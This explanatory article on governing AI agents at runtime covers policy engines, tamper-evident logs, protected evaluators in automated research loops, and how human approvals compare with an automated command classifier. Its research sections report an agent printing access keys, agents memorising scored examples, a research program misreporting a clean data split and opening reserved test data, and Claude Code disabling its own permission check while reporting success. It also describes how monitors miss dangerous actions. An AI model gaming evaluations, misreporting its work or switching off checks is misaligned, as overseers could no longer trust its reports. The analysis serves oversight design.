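5. **Execution.** The release service installs the new version. The governance plane has authorized the release but doesn't handle the software itself, which limits what a fault in the governance plane can break.
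6. **Record.** The log contains each decision with the action's hash, the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state. Each entry also includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The engine writes the entry when it decides, so the record exists even if the release then crashes.

Fatmi's central requirement is that an action A executes if and only if the decision function B returns "permit" for it under policy P and state S, written as Exec(A) ⟺ B(A, P, S) = PERMIT. B must always return the same decision for the same three inputs.

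The command that emptied the shop's database in the earlier example would have stopped at the second step, whether or not the developer was at her desk, because no rule allowed tests to connect to the live database.

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) trace a similar request through their company's product and add two precautions. The engine identifies the agent by the credential on its connection and ignores any name it supplies. The engine also checks the stop switch on every request, so a stopped agent can't take another governed action even if its credentials haven't expired. But the decision in their example goes back to the agent, which then "proceeds or does not". A denial is therefore binding only if the tool the agent calls also rejects unauthorized requests, as Fatmi's release service would.

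Several rules can apply to one request, so their order matters. *Agentao* (2026) combines hard safety checks, restrictions for the current run, the user's own rules and default settings. It keeps some operations forbidden whatever the ordinary rules allow, and prevents a broad permission from overriding a restriction on the current task. For example, a ban on touching payment data would still apply even if a developer had once clicked "always allow".

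Kaptein and colleagues, like Fatmi, want the decision to be deterministic, so that an auditor can get the same answer from the same inputs. Some products, such as Claude Code in its auto mode, use a language model as the check instead. Kaptein and colleagues would treat the model's output as one more step in the agent's history, which a fixed rule can take into account.

### One change to the policy

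After the release, the agent tries to reissue the invoices for the affected orders. No rule covers invoices, so the engine blocks the action. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, this block starts the policy change. The operator sees that an agent attempted an undefined action and decides whether to define it.

The system keeps one entry for each type of unknown action, because an agent that retries in a loop could otherwise fill the table. The entry includes the names of the action's settings but not their values. Nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

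Anyone, including the agent, can draft the new rule. Under Yang's design, a change that reduces the agent's authority can take effect at once, but one that expands it needs the owner's approval through a channel the model doesn't control. The invoice rule expands what the agent may do, so the shop's owner, or someone acting for her, has to approve it.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a flag-only mode first. The software records what it would have done but doesn't act, and the team compares the results with typical runs. The old rules have to stay in force during the trial, since flagging an action doesn't prevent it. Under the invoice rule, the agent still can't reissue anything, but the team can see which requests the new rule would have allowed.

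Suppose an agent starts work at nine under version 12 of the policy, and version 13 takes effect at ten. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, policy changes apply to all agents immediately, so version 13 governs the agent's next request. The log records the policy version at each step, so an auditor can judge a decision made at half past nine by the rules in force then. In Faramesh, an unused permit from version 12 also stops working, because it contains the policy version under which the engine issued it.

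A credential that the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to have it expire within minutes. But a policy change that takes effect immediately can leave a task half done. If version 13 of the policy forbids something the agent was in the middle of, such as updating 600 invoices, a person has to finish the job or undo it.

Faramesh also has an "auto-promotion" mode, in which the policy itself can change an action from denied to permitted. This might suit an action with a long clean record. But if the agent can influence that record, it can influence its own permissions, and keeping the policy separate from the agent no longer protects much.

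### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

Suppose the agent reads some customer orders to reproduce the discount bug, and an hour later it posts a bug report on the public website of the company that makes the payment software. The policy allows each action, but if the report includes one of the orders, a customer's address becomes public.

An ordinary permission list can't catch this, because it considers who is asking and what type of action they want, and ignores what happened earlier. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies on paths, where the path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. They write a policy as a function:

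π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is its path, s* is the action it proposes and Σ is a shared record about all the organisation's agents. (Fatmi instead uses A for an action and P for the policy.) The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. A permission list is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

One example policy scores any message to the outside world by the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, divided by the scale's maximum. If customer orders rate 4 out of 5, the bug report scores 0 before the agent reads them and 0.8 afterwards. Instead of rereading the whole history, the engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has approved anything. The shared record covers cases in which two agents each stay within their rules but together bring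 information across a barrier.

This policy is crude in that it checks what the agent has read but not what it is sending, so it gives a harmless bug report the same 0.8 as one containing a customer's address.

Combining policies can also lead the engine to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one policy as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), where πⱼ is the score from policy j. If 20 policies each return 5%, the combined score is 64%. The scores also aren't real probabilities yet. In the paper's example product, they indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough labelled records of past violations to calibrate them.

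Other designs use the same principle. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block unauthorized network communication after an agent has read sensitive local data, even when its rules permit each capability separately. *TraceGrant* (2026) links each action to an obligation in the task and to the remaining budget. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument for a single decision point, because the firewall, the identity system and the data controls would otherwise each decide without access to the agent's full plan.

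A person who approves actions one at a time can miss the same sequences. The developer might well approve the bug report if her prompt shows only the website's address. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want the policy to specify when to ask her and which earlier steps to show her.

### How much testing the designs have had

Parts of this approach are already in common use. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the large cloud providers offer permissions for groups of actions, separate credentials for each tool and access limited by role. The more complete designs have much less of a track record.

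| Design | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* (2026) | Tested on two coding-agent benchmarks | Caught every violation, with 2.3–5.0% false alarms, in runs whose actions it could model |
| Dhuri's gate | Small experiment with simulated services | Blocked all 5 attempts |
| Fatmi's Faramesh | Prototype that its maker tested on one computer | Half of decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, and 95% took 9.61 or less |
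| Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane | Private pilots | No measured outcomes |
| Kaptein and colleagues' path policies | Described, with a vendor's product as an example | No experiments |
| Yang's governance plane | Described only | None |

Tether infers what an agent is doing from its effects on the operating system, then applies rules that take earlier actions into account. Its result is the most encouraging one for rules about sequences of actions. If each of the shop's 40 daily pull requests came from one harmless run, Tether would raise one or two false alarms a day, which a team could tolerate. However, this result covers only runs whose actions Tether could model, and the unusual runs it leaves out may be the ones that most need checking.

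Faramesh's speed suggests that checking each action needn't slow an agent much, because a model usually takes far longer to choose the action. Its security results are harder to interpret. Fatmi reports that none of the listed attempts to bypass the check succeeded, but by the paper's own measure, about 7 in 10,000 actions ran without a valid permit in normal operation. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced deliberately.

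*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a larger effect for another system, PCAS, which raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. None of these figures comes from everyday use at a company, where people also have to write the rules and put up with the refusals.

### Where separation fails

Separation can fail by accident. In Dhuri's experiment, the test software left access keys for four AI vendors where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four while listing its settings. No run used another vendor's key. The exposure happened even though Dhuri was studying security boundaries.

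Enforcement can also fail when an action has an unguarded second route. A check on the email tool achieves little if the agent can write a program that sends email. Even if all programs must pass through the governance plane, a script may count as one step while performing fifty actions. Kaptein and colleagues describe complete enforcement as an assumption about the environment that their framework can't prove, and they recommend confining or forbidding code execution in high-risk settings. Coding agents need to run code, so much of the protection has to come from the sandbox.

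A third failure happens before the agent starts. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if someone has replaced one of the agent's software components with a compromised version, every step of their trace would run exactly as before. The log would accurately record a compromised agent making permitted requests.

### What enforced rules can't settle

A governance plane checks whether an agent is allowed to take an action, not whether the action is a good idea. In the release example, every check could pass even if the new discount is wrong. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions out of scope. Denying every action that no rule allows protects the shop against unforeseen types of action, but not against a permitted action in unforeseen circumstances.

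Strict rules also block useful work. Kaptein and colleagues note that the easiest way to have no violations is to refuse every request, so they define the goal as getting the most useful work done while keeping expected violations under a chosen limit. The shop's owner would have to say how many wrongly blocked releases she would accept to prevent one leaked address. Few people have an answer ready, and a team that gets too many refusals will be tempted to run its agents outside the system.

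Failing closed makes this trade-off sharper, because every agent that depends on the policy engine stops if the engine goes down. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this, since a system that lets everything through when it breaks gives no protection during a failure. For an agent with a small, fixed set of actions and no outside parties to convince, they consider simpler checks inside the agent's own program sufficient.

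The governance software also needs oversight, because it has privileged access and its makers increasingly automate it with agents. Oswal and Cadeddu put their own internal agents through the same identity checks, policy engine, stop switch and log as their customers' agents. They concede that this removes privileged exceptions but does not show that the controls are correct. Someone with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the log, and only a customer who had kept an earlier copy could prove it.

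They admit that a component meant to verify records showed a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. The status depended on the absence of errors, and a component that does no work produces none. As with a quiet dashboard, the remedy is to plant a fault. For the policy engine, that could be a harmless request that it should refuse and log.

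## How does the split work in an agent that runs research experiments?

Planting a fault is a good way to test a policy engine because the team knows which answer is right. It works less well in research, where nobody knows beforehand whether an idea will succeed. The team has to rely on the evaluator, so the evaluator is the part of a research agent's governance plane that most needs protecting.

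Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, published the best-known small example, *autoresearch*, in March (Karpathy, 2026). The program has a coding agent improve the training of a small language model overnight on one graphics processor (GPU). A person writes program.md, a page of instructions in plain English. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure. Under the instructions, the agent must not edit a third file, prepare.py, which holds the data and the evaluator.

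By Morris's test, the person is on the loop, because she changes program.md when the results disappoint her. She may delegate some of this editing too. In *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the investor Garry Tan quotes Karpathy as saying that program.md was already "90% AI written".

The evaluator measures how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen:

bits per byte = total prediction error ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

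A lower score is better, and the ln 2 only converts the units to bits. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and measuring error per token would make models with larger tokens look worse. Measuring error per byte allows a fair comparison.

The agent then repeats this cycle:

1. It reads the code and the record of earlier changes and proposes a new one, such as halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments.
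2. It edits train.py and trains a model for five minutes.
3. The evaluator measures the model's error on the validation text.
4. If the error has fallen, the agent saves the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. If the program crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and then drops the idea.
5. It starts again without asking anyone.

That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Tan reports one published run in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. A larger run on eight GPUs had kept 29 of 276.

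Because every experiment runs for a fixed five minutes, any two on the same machine are comparable, even if one uses a much larger model. Karpathy notes the drawback that people with different hardware can't compare their results. Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV named the pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and listed its parts as one file to change, one objectively testable metric and one time limit per experiment.

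### Which of these rules does software enforce?

The blogger charleslow, in *karpathy/autoresearch*, read the code and was surprised to find no mechanism to prevent cheating. Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, describes a further instruction about keeping the code simple. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What makes the agent comply |
|---|---|
| Edit only train.py | The instruction |
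| Leave the data and evaluator alone | The instruction |
| Train for five minutes | Code in train.py, which the agent may edit |
| Keep a change only if the error falls | The instruction, though version control preserves the old code |
| Reject a tiny gain that makes the code ugly | The agent's own judgement |
| Never stop to ask a person | The instruction |

So no software that the agent can't change enforces any of them. The time limit comes closest, but the agent could delete it. Karpathy also advises users to "disable all permissions", which turns off the permission prompts. As in the overnight Bun run, nobody can step in while the user sleeps. That is tolerable only if the machine holds nothing valuable.

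Making prepare.py read-only would help, but it wouldn't be enough. According to charleslow's description, train.py calls the evaluator and prints the score, so an agent could print a false score without changing the evaluator. A separate program would have to load the finished model and measure it.

charleslow concluded that the instructions were sufficient for this set-up with Claude, Anthropic's model. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that this depends on the agent. It describes 12 runs in which agents, all working in the same kind of loop, wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. One agent kept its methods general even when that cost it points. Another drove its error down by any available means, including memorising the very examples that determined its score. Each agent behaved consistently in all its runs. Anyone who compared only the scores would have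 preferred the second agent.

### Why the best of many runs looks better than it is

Even an honest agent with a protected evaluator will overstate its progress if it runs many experiments and picks the best score. Suppose it writes 20 versions of a program, each of which would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly, and tests each one on 100 validation questions. By chance, a version's score will vary around 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points.

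The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 69%, and the agent will report a gain of nine points. On 100 new questions, it will score about 60%. A single version tested once would have given an unbiased estimate, so the overstatement comes entirely from choosing the winner. *The Little Scientist* (2026) confirms that this overstatement doesn't require repeated improvement. In one-shot attempts at a genetics problem, scores on a small test tracked scores on a fuller benchmark for most attempts, but not for the very best ones.

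A larger validation set helps. With 10,000 questions, the same choice would overstate the gain by only 0.9 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect with a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the best versions, on two tasks that involve sorting short texts into categories:

| Validation items | Gain implied by the validation score | Gain on new items |
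|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25.0 points on both tasks | 1.6 and 4.1 points |
| 256 | 3.0 and 3.7 points | 0.8 and 1.9 points |

Part of the difference comes from the number of candidate versions. The method collected 114 and 80 with 16 items, and only 11 and 8 with 256. The real gains looked larger with 16 items, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure. So an exaggerated score doesn't prove that the search was useless, but nobody should report the winning score as the result.

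In a more extreme case from *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods, using results from six models, and cut the prediction error for those models from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

Some of the changes that autoresearch's agent kept in its 83-experiment run may have scored better only by luck. If none of the changes had any effect, and scores varied only because each training run starts from different random numbers, the chance that experiment n has the best score so far would be 1/n. Adding up those chances from the second experiment to the 83rd gives about four, so the agent would have kept about four useless changes. It kept 15, which suggests that most of them helped.

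One of the 15 was a 5% warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Karpathy reported that the gain from a 5% warmup did not reproduce. The estimate of four may also be too low, because a change that happens to suit the validation text keeps that advantage every time the agent measures it. Repeating the experiment on the same text won't reveal the problem.

The best evidence that the gains are real comes from tests on a larger model. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, about 20 changes that an agent found over two days also worked on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent hadn't chosen the changes by their effect on the larger model, so selection can't explain that improvement.

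### Keeping the final test closed

The usual remedy is to reserve some data that the search never uses. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lets an agent change its hypotheses, code and data freely, then freezes the chosen versions and evaluates them once on the reserved data. If the agent learned the result and kept working, the reserved data would become another validation set.

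*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes what happened when this protection existed only in writing. Meiklejohn was using an autonomous research program to build a system that identifies songs as the band Goose plays them live. He supplied the goal, the recordings and the rules, and the program chose and ran its own experiments.

Meiklejohn's first rule was to keep training and test data separate. The program learned from pairs of recordings and split the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in a training pair and, paired with a different recording, in a test pair. The program reported a clean split because no pair appeared twice. When Meiklejohn corrected the split, the reported performance dropped.

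He started again with a written procedure that permanently assigned each song to trying out ideas, choosing between them, or a final test. The final test contained 25 recordings of five songs, to be left unopened until the method was finished. The program used 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from opening them.

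The written method also ruled out assuming that the first and last 90 seconds of a track are composed and the middle is improvised. The new code made that assumption anyway, and the assumption spread into later analyses, figures and two draft blog posts before he stopped the run. A clean-up also left 1,120 files from both abandoned attempts in shared storage. A later project loaded 131 of them, though removing them barely changed its results.

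Meiklejohn now wants the software to reject any split in which training and test data share a performance, and to block access to reserved recordings until somebody logs their release. He doesn't want to check every data assignment himself afterwards, because a system that needs this has only automated "the production of work for a human auditor". His account covers one person's project, but the same failure can happen in others. An agent could acknowledge a rule, break it in code and produce a tidy report, and a supervisor who read only the reports would miss the violation.

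Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, builds several of these protections into AgenticRobotics, a system for improving the software that controls robots. A person sets the objective, including the metric, the target and the evaluation command, and the agents may not change it during the run. Worker agents propose and carry out changes. A separate controller reads the evaluation output directly rather than accepting the workers' figures. The reserved test stays locked until the end, and in a trial the lock blocked and logged three simulated attempts to read it early.

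The workers don't control the measurement, but the controller is itself a language model. Yu also tested a conventional program that recalculates the score from the individual trials and signs it. The program detected all six kinds of tampering in the test, while the system's current route detected none.

Yu's main trial, run in simulation, also shows the effect of selection. The goal was for a robot to succeed in more than 70% of attempts across ten tasks, starting from a reported 55%. In round 2 a version scored 63% in 100 attempts and became the champion, and no later version beat it. When Yu measured the champion repeatedly, over 1,200 attempts, it succeeded 56.5% of the time. Yu calculates that choosing the best of 27 such measurements overstates success by 9.8 percentage points.

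To avoid this, AgenticRobotics now replaces the champion outright only if the gain is at least 1.5w, where w allows for the luck in both scores:

w = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁ + 2) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂ + 2)]

Here n is the number of attempts and p is the success rate after adding one success and one failure. For scores of 55 and 63 out of 100, w is about 13 points, so a new version must lead by about 20. An operator can substitute a measured minimum for w, and Yu's 8-point minimum gives a threshold of 12. A gain below the threshold triggers a second comparison in which both versions start from the same situations. In Yu's replay, the 12-point threshold cut the overstatement from 9.8 points to 5.2.

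The system rarely recorded false progress under this rule, but it didn't find better robot software. Yu took eight successive versions from one training run, used five tasks to choose between them and held out the other five. The last version succeeded 60.0% of the time on the held-out tasks. Every method that chose by measured score did worse because the two sets of tasks favoured different versions, and the 12-point rule did worst, at 50.0%. A scripted stand-in for a person who picks the best observed score reached 54.0%, so replacing the agent with a person who used the same scores wouldn't have helped.

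Yu cautions that this training run improved steadily, which makes taking the last version hard to beat. In a run that got worse towards the end, the comparison might reverse. The evidence so far supports leaving such a system unattended, with little risk that it will record a false improvement, but it doesn't support the claim that the system chooses better than a person would.

### When the question is open-ended

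Karpathy, Meiklejohn and Yu each gave their agents a target that software could measure, at least in principle. But researchers often have to decide what to measure, which ideas deserve more work and when to start over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make those decisions alone.

The experiment used the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model's incoming data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

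The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix the harness and extend the deadline. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up claims that their data didn't support, so a monitor that looked only for misconduct would have found little to report.

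The agents went wrong when choosing a direction. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, many artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

An automated reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer mentioned many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

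Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent a hasty choice. The harness stopped the agents from writing for 48 hours, but another agent could waive the delay if it judged that they had explored enough. The working agents also lost track of their written instructions over the six days, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The new agent failed in much the same way as the earlier ones, but it spent the $3,000 budget in just over two days, while they had left more than half unspent.

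The experiment was careful but covered only a few cases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test what would happen if a person stepped in after five hours and told the agent to keep exploring. It shows where the agents needed better judgement, but not that a person's guidance would have produced a publishable paper.

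*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares autonomous and guided work. Its system, PaperClaw, proposes hypotheses, tests them and writes a paper, and a person can redirect it at any stage. A language model graded one paper from each mode on a ten-point scale. The results table gives the guided paper 7.0 overall and the autonomous one 6.5, but the text reports a tie at 7.0. The largest difference was in clarity, 8.0 against 7.1, while soundness and experimental rigour were equal.

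The two papers were on different topics, so the topic could explain the gap as easily as the guidance. Ye and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people help most when an autonomous run stalls. They cite a draft from a stalled run that had no measured results and scored 3.0, but they compare it with papers from other projects. To test their claim, they would need to guide the same project and see whether its score rose.

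### Why a number is easier to supervise from above

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes "destination-focused" research, which has a testable end state, from "direction-focused" research, in which a researcher follows a promising path without knowing where it leads. This helps explain the difference between these cases, since Autoresearch is the first kind and the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set are closer to the second.

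With a numerical target, a person can decide before the run what counts as better, and software can apply that decision to every experiment while she is away. In autoresearch, testing each change takes five minutes, and a change that raises the error does almost no harm because the agent restores the old code. The number can still be misleading, but she can estimate by how much and check using reserved data.

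Deciding what is worth studying offers few of these advantages. She can't write the rule in advance, because what counts as interesting depends partly on what the agent finds. A good line of research may also get worse results before it gets better ones, so a rule that keeps only improvements would discard it. The next measurement reveals a bad change to the code, but not a good idea that the agent dropped, because nobody runs the experiment that would have shown its value. In the project where the agent settled after five hours, that choice shaped the rest of a 120-hour schedule.

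The agenda adds that one wrong conclusion can invalidate every experiment that builds on it, and that the mistake becomes harder to trace as the work branches. It therefore proposes that people use their judgement at "decision junctions", such as when an agent is about to abandon a hypothesis, rather than only review the finished work.

Choosing a time limit also means judging what is worth studying. Autoresearch's five-minute limit favours changes that help a model learn quickly on one GPU. A method that paid off only after a day of training would lose every comparison, and the log would correctly record it as a failure. charleslow noted that most of the agent's changes adjusted settings such as learning rates, although it was free to redesign the whole model. The person who sets the limit has to notice which changes it favours, because this won't show in the agent's score.

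The agenda is a proposal, with no experiment showing that its approach works. Its author admits to habitually accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of typing a different one. A person can therefore be present at every decision point and still let the agent set the direction.

The author also describes asking Claude Code to find a way around its own automated permission check. Claude Code reported success, but several exchanges later the author searched the record and found that it had just switched the check off. The report had looked like a real result, and the author found the problem only by being suspicious enough to read how the agent had reached it.

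One commenter asked why people would need special tools to guide agents that had good judgement, and pointed out that departing from the original goal can be the whole point of research. The author conceded that the case for guidance is weaker if agents become as capable and well aligned as human researchers, but doubted that anyone can yet tell when that has happened. Another commenter worried that a supervisor who intervenes whenever an agent does something unexpected could stop the most valuable work, because important discoveries often begin as anomalies.

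## Is a person or an automated check better at stopping a dangerous action?

Deciding whether one command may run is a narrower job than choosing a direction for research, which takes judgement that is hard to write down in advance. Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has by default left most decisions about commands to a second language model, a setup Anthropic calls auto mode. A developer who uses it is no longer in the loop for most commands, because the agent waits for the second model's decision instead of hers.

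Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for the change. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures the problem more directly.

### The test with 1,053 people

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

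Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

That decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't have made people nearly as good as the automated check at stopping it.

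A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't give one for the experiment, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate for the version released in March, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. So the check does distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, though Anthropic measured the two rates on different versions and different commands.

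### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The person catches 6 of the 116 commands that the check misses (5.2%), or about one in every 175 dangerous commands. To catch them, the person also has to answer all the harmless prompts. The check catches 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the person would have allowed (88%).

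People caught 6 of the check's 116 misses. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%), so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well. With only 6 catches, the true share of misses that people would catch could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could be one or two commands that the check got wrong repeatedly.

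The 5.2% figure is for someone who has been answering routine prompts throughout a session. The experiment didn't test what she would catch if she saw only the few prompts that the check flagged as doubtful.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Fatigue can't explain why OpenAI's equivalent automated check approves about 99% of the requests it examines (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

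Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude asks for approval. A rejected plan may only mean that the developer wants the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, people evidently read plans, which come up rarely, are written in ordinary language, and usually concern something the developer has an opinion about.

Developers also say they are less careful with actions than with code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Awareness of the risk made no visible difference, and developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

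*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that a user who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so her clicks aren't good evidence that she wants the software to make the same decision for her next time.

People miss dangerous actions partly because approval prompts tell them too little. Most prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the case where the user gets the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

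People did much better in an experiment with fewer, clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

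The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Yan's counts imply that standing rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, automated review about 54%, and people approving each action about 60%. The difference between people and automated review is small relative to the margins of error, so the two seem to have done about equally well.

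Several differences could explain why people refused about 60% of the bad actions in Yan's experiment but 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words. Nearly two in five of the 18 prompts called for a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones. Yan's actions were also everyday errands rather than shell commands, and the automated review wasn't Claude Code's, so the experiment doesn't overturn Anthropic's result for programmers. It does suggest that the 13.6% rate depends as much on the kind of prompt as on the people answering it.

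Yan's third group also shows that a policy can fail to replace approvals. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, 133 did so because the user approved them when asked.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code doesn't send every tool call to the check. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 sets out a fixed order, in which the first matching step decides:

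1. **The user's and the organisation's rules.** Any "deny", "ask" or "allow" settings for a tool apply first. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for every Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the check.
2. **Reading and editing.** Claude may read files and edit those in the project's directory without a check. Edits to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, go to the check instead. The first time Claude reads something outside the project, the software asks the user.
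3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This covers most shell commands, network requests and messages to other agents.

If the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the person. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. If the classifier returns no verdict, the call doesn't run.

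The classifier also applies its own rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in a separate guide. "Hard deny" rules come first, and nothing the user says in the conversation can override them. The only built-in hard rule forbids data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private data outside the trusted environment. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Next come "soft deny" rules against destructive acts such as force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. An exception in the settings can lift a soft rule, and so can a specific request from the user, such as "force-push this branch", but a general one like "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

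Which actions are always blocked depends on the settings. An organisation can add its own hard rules, but anyone who replaces the list without keeping the defaults loses the built-in rule against exfiltration.

The classifier sees the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the project's instruction file, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it reads. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, much as Fatmi's design discards the agent's reasons for a release. It left out the contents because an attacker would hide instructions there. As a result, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it.

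In the online shop example, an outdated configuration file had pointed the test command at the live database. Many developers permanently allow their usual test command, and auto mode keeps narrow rules like that in force, so the command would run at the first step without reaching the classifier. Without such a rule, the classifier would receive the command and the database address in it, but not the configuration file. It would have to recognise the live database from the name in the address alone. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but it adds some delay.

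### What gets past it

The March version examined each call in up to two passes. The first was a quick yes-or-no answer, tuned to err towards blocking. The model reasoned at length only about calls that the first pass had flagged. Anthropic published the results of both:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

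The second pass removed most of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many bad actions. That trade is understandable, because a developer can't work with a tool that blocks one harmless command in twelve, but it is a choice to accept more danger. The 17% figure is also based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

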